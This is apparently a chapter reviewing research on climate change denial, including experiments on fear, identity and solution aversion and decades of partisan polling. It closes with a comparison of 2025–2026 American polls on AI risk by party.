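To test whether people reason in ways that serve their group, researchers would need to compare liberals and conservatives who start with the same opinion about the climate, and give randomly chosen people more or less time to think about a new argument. If people do reason this way, extra thought should push the liberals and conservatives apart. If they rely instead on what they already believe and whom they already trust, extra thought should bring their verdict closer to their earlier opinion, whatever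 their party. The 2012 survey data do not allow this comparison because they do not include what people believed before they acquired their knowledge.

*Science Denial* cites a German study in which people who were more inclined to submit to authority were also more environmentalist, perhaps because parties across the German political spectrum supported environmental protection. The direction of the effect evidently depends on what the authorities endorse. But people might follow authorities out of loyalty or because they assume the authorities know best, and comparing countries does little to show which.

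Kahan and colleagues recommend using speakers from varied cultural backgrounds, so that each community hears the science from someone it has an affinity with. If this works, its success is limited as evidence in the same way. A rancher who explains climate change to other ranchers makes it socially easier for them to agree, but they also have reason to trust him, and either could explain why he persuades them.

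## Experiments that raise fear or change the proposed solution

Experiments can separate the effects of fear and group loyalty better than surveys can, because researchers randomly assign what people read. Some experiments vary whether people read a frightening message, and others vary whether the proposed solution is a tax or new technology.

Experiments with frightening messages test whether fear causes denial, and also whether it acts through identity by pushing groups further apart. Changing the proposed solution tests identity more directly, because the danger stays the same while some solutions offend a party's supporters and others don't.

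### Alarm and the belief in a just world

The best-known evidence that alarming messages backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011). Feinberg and Willer proposed that people doubt climate science to protect their *belief in a just world*, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. Climate change conflicts with this belief because much of the harm will fall on children who did nothing to cause the problem.

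Their first experiment involved 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley. They had already measured the students' scepticism and belief in a just world. All the students read a news article that opened with the same facts about global warming, but one version ended with warnings of catastrophe and the other with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the catastrophic ending made students more sceptical, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world. Students with that strong belief became less sceptical when they read the hopeful ending.

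The second experiment had 45 volunteers from 30 American cities, recruited through the classified advertising website Craigslist. Half unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, to bring a just world to mind, and the rest unscrambled sentences without that message. Everyone then watched a video that showed global warming putting innocent children in danger. Afterwards, the volunteers who had read about justice were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions than the others.

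The first experiment varied whether the article offered a solution, and the second varied whether people had justice in mind when they saw the danger. Neither varied how frightening the facts were, so the results are better evidence about hopelessness and unfairness than about fear in general. The hopeful article also promised new technology, which few people of any party dislike, so some of its success may have come from the choice of remedy.

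The samples were also very small. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. With 22 or 23 people per group, *d* has to be about 0.85 for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it, which is a very large effect for a word puzzle to have. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate will be statistically significant.

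Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern, and in 2021 they joined two other researchers in planning replications with 6,860 participants. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes the original studies as underpowered and adds that public opinion had shifted since. The paper presents a plan without results, so it weakens confidence in the 2011 finding but doesn't overturn it.

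### Fear acting through party and values

*Terror management theory* predicts more specifically how fear and identity might combine. According to the theory, people cope with knowing they will die by relying on a worldview that makes life meaningful. They attend to the immediate danger while they are thinking about death, then defend their worldview more strongly once death is no longer on their mind. For a Republican whose worldview includes doubt about climate change, a reminder of death should therefore reduce denial at first and increase it later.

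In *The impact of death priming on climate change denial*, Gerber and Anaki (2024) tested this on 219 American Democrats and Republicans. Some answered 15 true-or-false questions about dying, such as whether they were very much afraid to die. The others answered similar questions about pain. Either immediately afterward or after a five-minute word puzzle, participants used a six-point scale to rate 16 statements that measured climate change denial.

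Among people who rated the statements immediately, those who had answered questions about death had an average denial score of 3.37, compared with 3.69 for those who had answered questions about pain. This counts against the simple explanation that fear causes denial, because people who had just been thinking about their own death were more willing to accept a danger. However, the questions never mentioned the climate, so participants' fear was about dying in general.

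The later increase among Republicans is the part that would support fear acting through identity, and it is much less secure. These are the average denial scores of the four Republican groups:

| When they rated denial | After questions about death | After questions about pain |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.57 (37 people) | 3.95 (28 people) |
| After the word puzzle | 3.99 (22 people) | 3.38 (27 people) |

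After the puzzle, Republicans reminded of death scored about 0.6 points higher than Republicans reminded of pain. But the two pain groups, neither of which was reminded of death, also differed from each other by almost 0.6 points. A word puzzle is unlikely to change whether Republicans accept climate science, so that difference is probably due to chance in who ended up in each group. Much of the apparent effect of the death reminder depends on the same low score, from the pain group that did the puzzle.

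The overall pattern among Republicans was also statistically significant only after Gerber and Anaki adjusted for how politically active people said they were. Participants reported their political activity after answering the death questions, which may have affected their answers. The experiment did not establish that the two parties responded differently, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 36% of the time. Gerber and Anaki call the finding preliminary and ask for larger studies.

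Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of communicating climate change threat*, used a threat about the climate itself. In July 2021 they showed 286 British residents a Greenpeace film about two coastal villages in Wales that the authorities expect to abandon to the rising sea. Another 284 watched a physics demonstration of how greenhouse gases absorb heat. Before the films, everyone answered questions about whether they valued conformity and tradition more than independence, a preference the researchers call an authoritarian predisposition.

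The Welsh film raised people's average anger about climate change from 64 to 72 out of 100. The film had no direct effect on their willingness to act, but angrier people were more willing. Spaiser and colleagues also asked about worry but left it out of their main analysis because it predicted nothing useful.

People who valued conformity were less angry in both groups, though the film seems to have raised their anger about as much as anyone else's. It also made them slightly more authoritarian in their opinions on subjects unrelated to the climate, such as how harshly to punish criminals. Spaiser and colleagues suggest that such people suppress their anger at leaders who have failed to deal with climate change and direct it at groups they see as different. Their estimates give this idea little support, because the link between an authoritarian predisposition and authoritarian opinions was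 0.001 through low anger, compared with 0.279 directly. They acknowledge that people who value conformity may also have been less angry because they already doubted climate change.

The experiment therefore offers some evidence that a climate threat leads certain people to hold on to their existing values. It measured anger, opinions and willingness to act, but not belief in climate change, so it does not show that they hold on to disbelief. The two films also differed in more than the amount of threat, since one featured villagers losing their homes and the other featured a thermal camera.

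### Threat and the sense that one can act

Researchers who study health campaigns often advise pairing a frightening message with something people can do. The advice comes from *protection motivation theory*, which says that people act against a danger when they see a threat and have a sense of *efficacy*. Seeing a threat means believing that the danger is serious and likely to reach them. Efficacy is the belief that they can do something and that it would work. In an earlier experiment on health, people who saw a high threat but felt unable to cope formed only unhelpful intentions. If climate denial works the same way, fear without efficacy should lead to denial.

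*Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* (Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe, 2024) combined the results of seven online experiments on 3,761 American adults. In some, people imagined their neighbourhood 30 years in the future, after the world had either dealt with its environmental problems or let them get worse. Other experiments described how quickly the air cleared over two Indian cities during the Covid lockdown, or how accurately scientists had predicted the pandemic.

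On average, messages about danger raised perceived threat by a small amount, 0.21 standard deviations, and messages about efficacy raised the sense of efficacy by the same amount. In the combined data, the researchers could not detect any change in intentions to reduce emissions or to press politicians for action.

The danger messages had most of their effect on people Frantz and colleagues class as deniers, although the difference between deniers and people who accepted the science was not quite statistically significant. This fits poorly with the fear explanation, because people who reject the science to protect themselves from fear should be the hardest to alarm. People who already accepted the science may have had little room to see the threat as any greater.

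These experiments could not test the combination of high threat and high efficacy that the theory recommends, because the messages meant to raise both did not clearly raise either. Frantz and colleagues also sorted people into groups by their belief in climate change, so they did not test whether a frightening message changed that belief.

Only 5% of deniers chose the highest rating on every efficacy question, although someone who thinks a problem does not exist could logically say that it would be very easy to solve. The rest answered much as other people did. Those who saw more threat and felt more able to act also intended to do more. Together with politics, ethnicity and gender, these judgements accounted for 43% of the variation in deniers' intentions, compared with 27% among people who accepted the science.

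Frantz and colleagues suggest that many deniers may reject climate change mainly to express their political identity, and may think about it much as other people do when the question isn't whether it is real. This resembles Kahan's argument about what people mean when they answer a pollster. But the study counted people as deniers if they thought the Earth was warming from mostly natural causes. They could fear a flood and take precautions without contradicting their doubt that humans are to blame.

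### How much a message can change

Larger studies can detect smaller effects, and the largest is the trial in 63 countries, which also tested the patriotic message. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the trial's data, reports 258 researchers and 59,508 eligible participants between July 2022 and July 2023. They were divided among eleven interventions and a control group, with roughly 5,000 participants in each. By the rule of thumb above, a comparison of that size can detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations.

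In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven interventions, one of which was meant to produce negative emotions. It gave people scientific facts about the effects of climate change in the gloomy style that campaigners often use. This intervention increased sharing of climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the others. The largest gain in belief was only 2.3%, and it came from a different intervention, which made climate change feel closer to people's own lives. The gloomy message therefore raised average belief by less than 2.3%, if at all.

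This suggests that alarm makes people more likely to pass on a message but does little to change their minds. In their summary of the trial, Vlasceanu and colleagues mention harm only to the tree-planting task, not to belief. They also say that the benefits were mostly limited to people who were not already sceptics. If such messages have no effect on sceptics, that fits the identity explanation better than the fear explanation, which predicts that alarm will strengthen their disbelief. Ordinary distrust could also explain the lack of effect.

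A meta-analysis of American experiments found similarly small effects. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. The experiments measured attitudes in different ways, so the researchers converted each result into a common unit called *g*:

*g* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ *s* × [1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9)]

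Here *s* is the standard deviation within the groups and *N* is the total number of people in both groups. The part in brackets corrects for small samples, which make differences look slightly too large. With 45 people, the correction reduces the result by less than 2%.

The average effect was *g* = 0.08. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who received a message would be more concerned about climate change, or more supportive of action, than about 53% of people who did not. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues estimated the difference in belief between liberals and conservatives in the international trial at 0.35 on a similar measure, more than four times the average effect of a message. This political gap is wider among Americans than among most other people.

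Rode and colleagues estimate that the average effect is probably between 0.05 and 0.10. The true effect of any particular new message is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.19, so a message might backfire slightly, but a large backfire would be unusual.

The meta-analysis cannot show whether fear in particular backfires, because it included too few studies of emotion to separate frightening messages from hopeful ones. Effects did not clearly differ between types of message, but fear and hope could have opposite effects that are hidden when they are grouped together.

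Rode and colleagues expected conservatives to respond less than liberals, because they thought conservatives would reject information that clashed with their views, but found no significant difference. Orchinik and colleagues also did not detect one when they told people how many scientists agreed about climate change. Both results count against the version of the identity explanation in which people resist each new piece of evidence. They count less strongly against the version in which people mostly follow sources they already trust.

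Rode and colleagues also found that messages designed to create doubt had larger effects than messages designed to build belief. So organised campaigns against climate science could have persuaded many people who had no strong motive to deny it.

### The same danger with a different remedy

All these experiments changed how people felt about the danger. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay instead kept the danger the same and varied the proposed solution. They argued that people may show *solution aversion*, meaning that they doubt a problem because they dislike the solution usually proposed for it.

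In Campbell and Kay's main climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some also read about a policy to deal with the warming through government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while the others read about a policy that relied on the free market, such as through new green technology. Campbell and Kay then asked them how much they thought the temperature would rise.

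Among Republicans, 22% expected warming at least as large as the statement said when the proposed solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The solution made no difference to Democrats' expectations, perhaps because neither version offended them.

Fear of the catastrophe cannot easily explain this result, because both groups of Republicans read the same forecast. If the market remedy made the danger feel easier to solve and so less frightening, as the hopeful ending may have done in Feinberg and Willer's experiment, it should have reassured some Democrats too.

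Campbell and Kay also found solution aversion among liberals. They asked people about violent home break-ins and proposed either looser or tighter gun laws as the solution. When the proposal was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control thought such break-ins were less common. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to Republicans or to climate change, which makes it more useful for thinking about other disputed dangers.

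In the climate experiment, participants judged the amount of warming forecast in a statement, so the 78% of Republicans who expected less were not all denying that the planet was warming. The change from 22% to 55% is surprisingly large. If opinions follow a bell curve, it is about 0.9 standard deviations, far above the range that Rode and colleagues would expect for a new message. A large replication might well find a much smaller effect.

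Distrust of scientists could also produce this result. Some Republicans suspect scientists of exaggerating warming to justify more government. That suspicion seems more plausible when a message ends with a carbon tax than when it ends with business innovation. Researchers could separate distrust from ideology by attributing the forecast and the remedy to different people, so that participants couldn't infer the forecaster's motives from the remedy.

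Even so, Campbell and Kay's experiment is the clearest sign so far that ideology can affect what people say about the facts. Changing the proposed solution influenced Republicans, whose principles were at stake, whereas the patriotic message, which also tried to make climate action fit people's values, influenced liberals and conservatives alike.

### Denial as a private excuse

People may also have a selfish reason for denial. Someone who flies often and drives a large car would feel less guilty if climate change were not real. Norgaard observed this kind of guilt in Bygdaby, and it could influence people of any party.

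The economists Lasse Stoetzer and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (2024), with about 4,000 American adults. They gave people $20 and divided them at random into two groups. One group could only split the money between two organisations that fight climate change, while the other could also keep it. Anyone who kept the money had a reason to decide that climate change was not much of a problem.

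Nearly half of the people who could keep the money did so. Stoetzer and Zimmermann then compared the climate beliefs of everyone in each group, rather than comparing people who kept the money with people who gave it away, because people who doubt climate change are probably less likely to donate in the first place. If some people had talked themselves out of believing, average belief should have been lower in the group that could keep the money. It was not, and further experiments had the same result.

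This is good evidence against one form of motivated denial, with two reservations. First, only about half of the tempted group had anything to excuse, so a drop of four points among that half would have lowered the whole group's average by only about two. Second, keeping $20 in a survey is a small wrong compared with years of driving and flying, for which people may need a much better excuse.

The result also applies only to literal denial. A person who keeps the money can still believe in climate change and tell himself that $20 would make no difference, which is closer to the rationalization Wullenkord measured in Germany. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that denial may instead be part of the political identity of certain groups. Their experiment makes that more plausible by weakening a rival explanation, but it did not test identity directly.

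### What a few minutes of fear can show

None of these experiments strongly supports the claim that fear makes people reject climate science. Feinberg and Willer come closest, but their samples were tiny. The evidence that fear acts through identity is an uncertain rise in denial among Republicans reminded of death and a slight shift in the opinions of British people who value conformity. The evidence for ideology comes mainly from Campbell and Kay. Their design suits the question better, but their result needs repeating on a large scale.

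The results for fear are weak partly because the messages raised little fear. The danger messages that Frantz and colleagues studied raised perceived threat by only 0.21 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of threat added half a standard deviation of disbelief, these messages would raise disbelief by about 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 3,000 people to detect that reliably, and Gerber and Anaki had 219. The international trial was large enough, but its message could still have driven a minority into denial without this showing in the average.

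These experiments also usually test a brief scare rather than lasting dread. Participants read or watch something for a few minutes and answer questions straight afterwards, so researchers don't learn whether people slowly persuade themselves over the following months that the danger is exaggerated. Most participants have been hearing about climate change for years. If fear led some of them to reject it long ago, their reaction to one more message will not show how that happened.

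Experiments also tend to prevent people from avoiding the subject, which is the response to fear with the best evidence. In Bygdaby and in the German survey, people troubled by climate change avoided the subject. A participant in an online study has agreed to read the message and is paid to finish it. A better experiment would let people stop reading whenever they liked, record who stopped, and ask everyone the same questions again some months later.

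## Records over time and across countries: how climate change became a party issue

Pollsters have asked Americans some of the same questions about the climate for more than 35 years. Their records can show slow changes that a short experiment would miss, and when disbelief in climate change became linked to party. Comparisons between countries can show whether the same link exists elsewhere.

### How the gap opened

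Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about various environmental problems. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared the answers from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans were almost equally worried about global warming.

By 2000, Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to worry "a great deal" about climate change, according to an essay for the Breakthrough Institute. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* puts the average gap at 34 points for 2009 to 2016 and 58 points since 2017. In March 2026, 6% of Republicans worried a great deal, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded for them.

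Guber also combined people's worry about six environmental problems, including global warming, into a score from 0 to 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat would score about 1.0 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The difference was 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Politics and these other characteristics together accounted for 2% of the variation in scores in 1990 and 16% in 2010.

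Beliefs about the cause of warming also moved apart. Since 2001, Gallup has asked whether rising temperatures are due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, give the share who chose human activities:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 53% | 70% | 17 |
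| 2008 | 40% | 72% | 32 |
| 2010 | 31% | 68% | 37 |
| 2013 | 35% | 77% | 42 |
| 2016 | 43% | 84% | 41 |

These figures count independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Gallup's latest report counts independents separately, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they show the same trend. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activities. In 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans did, widening the gap from 20 points to 62.

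The Pew Research Center, which words its question differently, found a 54-point gap in March 2026, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans naming human activity. *Americans on what causes climate change* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. Answers differ by age only among Republicans, with about four in ten of those under 30 naming human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 or older.

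These polls sample different people each time, so some of the change may come from people switching parties. Suppose each party has 100 supporters and 60 of them believe in human-caused warming. If 20 Republican believers become Democrats and 20 Democratic doubters become Republicans, belief falls to 40% among Republicans and rises to 80% among Democrats, though nobody has changed their mind about the climate.

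The national figures are consistent with people having switched parties rather than changed their minds. 61% of Americans blamed human activities for global warming in 2001 and 64% did in 2026, so most of the movement in the parties' figures cancelled out. But switching parties cannot change the national total, which fell from 58% in 2008 to 50% in 2010, so at least some people changed their minds in those years.

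### Organised opposition to climate science

The partisan gap opened after a campaign against climate science had begun. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) dates the campaign to the early 1990s. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro raised the prospect of international environmental rules, and conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians organised against them. Fossil fuel companies and their business allies also tried to discredit the evidence for warming.

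McCright and Dunlap draw partly on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, for this history and the motive behind it. A binding treaty on emissions threatened things conservatives valued, including free markets, economic growth and national sovereignty.

The campaign relied on a few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. McCright (2009) notes in *Social Bases of Climate Change* that most of them benefited from ties to fossil fuel associations and conservative think tanks. American journalists tried to be fair by reporting both sides, which gave these scientists far more attention than their standing in the field justified. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders promoted the same scientists and attacked mainstream research.

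Many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking the science after the Kyoto conference of 1997, with ExxonMobil a prominent exception. The party gap still grew quickly in the following decade. By then conservative organisations and politicians, some with wealthy backers, were continuing the campaign. Jacquet and colleagues report that sociologists link the rise of climate change denial to strategists such as the heir Richard Mellon Scaife and the Koch brothers, owners of a large industrial company. By 2014 the Kochs had given at least $48 million to groups that actively deny global warming.

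This history shows that people tried to create doubt, but not how much they created. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that little evidence shows the campaign reached or influenced the public directly. It could still have worked indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians and activists whom voters then followed. Dunlap and colleagues describe something like this after Barack Obama's election in 2008, when doubt about climate change became normal among leading Republicans.

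### Party cues in the news

Two studies compared changes in public opinion with events and news coverage. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of national concern from 2002 to 2010. It tested five possible influences on that concern, including extreme weather and the public's access to scientific information.

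Extreme weather had no effect on national concern, and scientific information had very little. Brulle and colleagues conclude that efforts by political leaders and advocacy groups to mobilise people were critical. However, nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, which is few for separating five influences. The study also explains changes in national concern, which can rise or fall while the gap between the parties stays the same.

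Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014. They compared it with an automated analysis of possible causes. Cues from leading Democrats were the most consistent predictor of scepticism, including among Republicans. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats spoke up more for climate science.

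To see which came first, researchers can check whether each series helps to predict the other. The simplest version uses two equations:

scepticism now = *a* + *b* × scepticism last quarter + *c* × cues last quarter

cues now = *d* + *e* × cues last quarter + *f* × scepticism last quarter

If *c* is clearly different from zero and *f* is not, cues lead opinion. In a passage quoted by ZME Science (2020), Merkley and Stecula report that Democratic cues "lead, rather than follow, public opinion" on climate change. According to Big Think, changes in opinion did not predict the number or direction of the cues.

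Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with nearly 3,000 adults, who read a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results further supported the idea that cues from politicians can make some people more sceptical.

This kind of backlash fits the identity explanation better than it fits simple distrust. People who thought Democrats' statements worthless as evidence would ignore them and keep their opinion. People who become more sceptical are either reacting against the other party or treating its support as a sign that the claim is false. They may also expect Democrats to propose regulation, in which case some of the backlash could be solution aversion.

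Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two scientific findings that many conservatives doubt. Conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their scepticism about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives who followed the news were simply more hostile to science, they should have doubted evolution more as well. The contrast suggests that what politicians and commentators said about the climate contributed to conservatives' scepticism.

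People may also pick up their party's position from friends and neighbours. Magnus estimates in a working paper that social pressure influences American opinion on climate change much more than the media do. The model predicts that if Republicans controlled all the media, concern in Democratic counties would rise slightly, though nobody has observed such a situation. A politician's cue could still start a change in opinion that neighbours then spread.

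### Whether politicians lead or follow

Politicians also have reasons to follow their voters. Dunlap and colleagues point out that conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats are especially likely to vote and be politically active, so candidates have to take their views into account. In 2016, 29% of conservative Republicans and 90% of liberal Democrats thought humans were the main cause of warming. A Republican candidate could lose a primary election for accepting the science.

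Comparing one quarter with the next could easily miss this pressure. Voters may not replace a moderate politician until the next election, or the politician may anticipate their reaction and say nothing. Another event, such as Congress considering a climate bill, can also affect both series. Democrats then talk about the climate more and opponents advertise against the bill, so scepticism might rise even if nobody reacted to the Democrats.

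Still, the early record suggests that politicians divided before the public did. According to Guber, environmental votes in Congress had long split along party lines, yet researchers in 1980 concluded that party was not a crucial factor in the public's environmental concern. The partisan gap in public opinion on global warming appeared later, as more people became familiar with the issue. The share of Americans who said they did not understand it at all fell from 22% in 1992 to 3% by 2010.

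Before the 2008 presidential election, Dunlap and McCright suggested that a victory for the Republican candidate, John McCain, who had been one of his party's few leaders on climate change in the Senate, might reduce scepticism among ordinary Republicans. They thought Republican scepticism might keep growing if Obama won. Obama won, and between 2008 and 2010 the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell from 42% to 29%.

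That fits their prediction, but belief also fell among Democrats, from 76% to 70%. The country was in a deep recession, and in late 2009 critics used leaked emails to accuse climate scientists of manipulating data. Either could have affected belief in both parties. Jacquet and colleagues conclude that leaders' influence and the public's motives often reinforce each other, which seems the most reasonable reading of the American record.

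### The link in other countries

In 2018 Hornsey, Harris and Fielding compared 25 countries and found that the link between conservative beliefs and rejecting climate science was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the other 24. If conservative beliefs by themselves led people to reject the science, the link should be similar everywhere.

In *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed reanalysed those data together with two larger surveys. For each dataset, the table gives the average difference between people furthest to the right and those furthest to the left, with answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means people on the right believed less, or were less concerned or less supportive.

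| Survey | Countries | Question | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey, 2016 | 22 | Are humans the cause? | −0.05 |
| European Social Survey, 2016 | 22 | Support for climate policies | −0.09 |
| World Values Survey, 2005–2009 | 45 | How serious is it? | −0.05 |
| Hornsey, Harris and Fielding's data | 25 | Are humans the cause? | −0.12 |

These differences are small. In the European survey, politics, age, gender, education and national development together accounted for about 3% of the variation in belief about the cause of climate change.

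The link was stronger in more developed countries. Czarnek and colleagues measured development with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. For belief in human causes in Europe, their estimate for people with average education works out as

difference between right and left = −0.05 − 0.88 × (country's index − average index)

The difference is about −0.09 in a country 0.05 above the average and about −0.01 in a country 0.05 below it, where left and right hardly differ. Both larger surveys show a stronger link in more developed countries. The 25-country data show the same pattern, but that result could be due to chance.

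One possible explanation is that people in rich countries have more to lose from cutting emissions. In the 25-country data, the difference between right and left was −0.19 where emissions per person were high and close to zero where they were low. But in Europe, emissions made no detectable difference to the link between politics and belief that humans cause climate change, and the right was further from the left on climate policies in countries with low emissions.

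The World Values Survey also shows that education divides left and right on climate change in some countries but not others. In countries with high emissions, more educated people on the left thought climate change was more serious, while education made no clear difference on the right. In countries with low emissions, more educated people on both sides were more concerned, and this link was slightly stronger on the right.

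"Left" and "right" mean different things in different countries, which could make the link look weaker than it is. Czarnek and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using people's views on cultural questions. In Europe, cultural conservatives were less aware of climate change than cultural liberals, and the difference was again larger in more developed countries. More specific measures of ideology can also show stronger links, as Wullenkord found in Germany.

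News coverage may explain part of the difference between countries. Jacquet and colleagues describe a study of 2,064 newspaper and magazine articles from six countries, published between November 2009 and February 2010. A third of the American articles expressed scepticism about climate change, the highest share of the six. That fits an explanation based on organised opposition and party cues, though editors may have been printing what their readers already believed.

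### What a shared fear could still explain

A fear that all humans share cannot by itself explain why the party gap was close to zero in 1990 and is now very large, or why left and right differ much more in some countries than in others. Even if fear grew as people learned about the danger, that would not explain the gap, because Democrats learned about it too and became more likely to accept the science.

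Fear might still contribute to denial where a party makes disbelief respectable, but the polls can't test this because they don't measure who was frightened before the parties divided over climate change.

The records are more consistent with fear as a cause of avoidance. In the April 2026 survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 66% of Americans were worried about global warming and 69% rarely or never discussed it, so at least 35% were worried but seldom talked about it. Disbelief can't explain their silence, but fear may, although some of them may just think that talking would achieve nothing.

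## Polls on AI risk: how far opinion divides by party

Over about twenty years, climate change went from a worry that Democrats and Republicans shared to one that sharply divides them. Pollsters have been asking about AI for a much shorter time, but by autumn 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans on most questions about it. The size of the gap depended heavily on the question, but it was always much smaller than the 62-point gap Gallup found that year on whether humans are causing global warming.

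### What each party says about the danger

Most Americans in both parties think AI could do serious harm. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans see it as a risk to society. In April 2025, a University of Massachusetts poll found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future.

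In September 2026 the news organisation Politico published a more detailed poll, for which the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 presidential vote. In this breakdown, 61% of voters on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On each side, 17% said it almost certainly would. Another 17% on the right and 26% on the left called the risk significant, and 27% and 29% respectively called it moderate.

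Democrats and Republicans differed more on other questions about danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

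The party gap on policy questions varied just as much. YouGov (2026) found only a small gap in early summer over whether AI was advancing too quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that found a much larger gap on a similar question. On regulation, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a wide gap, while Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) shows a narrow one.

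The table puts these polls together, with questions about danger first and questions about policy after them. Quotation marks show a pollster's own words.

| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts, April 2025 | AI threatens humanity's future | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Eom and colleagues, June 2026 | AI is a risk to society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
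| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | "High risk" of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
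| Rutgers University, 5 July–1 August 2026 | AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |

Politico's figures compare 2024 voters on the left and right, while the others compare people by party.

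### Why the gap changes with the question

Democrats and Republicans tend to agree when a poll asks only whether AI is a risk to society, because people can say yes whether they think the danger is small but real or expect AI to kill everyone. The parties differ more when asked whether the danger is "very serious", and Democrats more often say it is.

In the October poll, Democrats were two thirds more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. That gap is not trivial, though it is smaller than the gap on regulation in the same poll. The Politico poll, by contrast, comes close to showing that the parties agree AI might destroy humanity and differ only over how urgently to respond.

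Pollsters also ask people to judge different things about regulation. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, President Trump was in office, so the question was partly about him. A Republican who wants strict rules but trusts the president might say that the government has done about enough. Rutgers asked what people wanted, and the party gap was 5 points, compared with 22 in the Annenberg poll. However, Rutgers did not select people at random, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

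Comparing answers within one survey avoids that problem. Annenberg asked the same people in June and July what effect AI would have on the country and on particular areas of life over the next ten years. These are the shares who expected a negative effect:

| Effect of AI on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
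| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |

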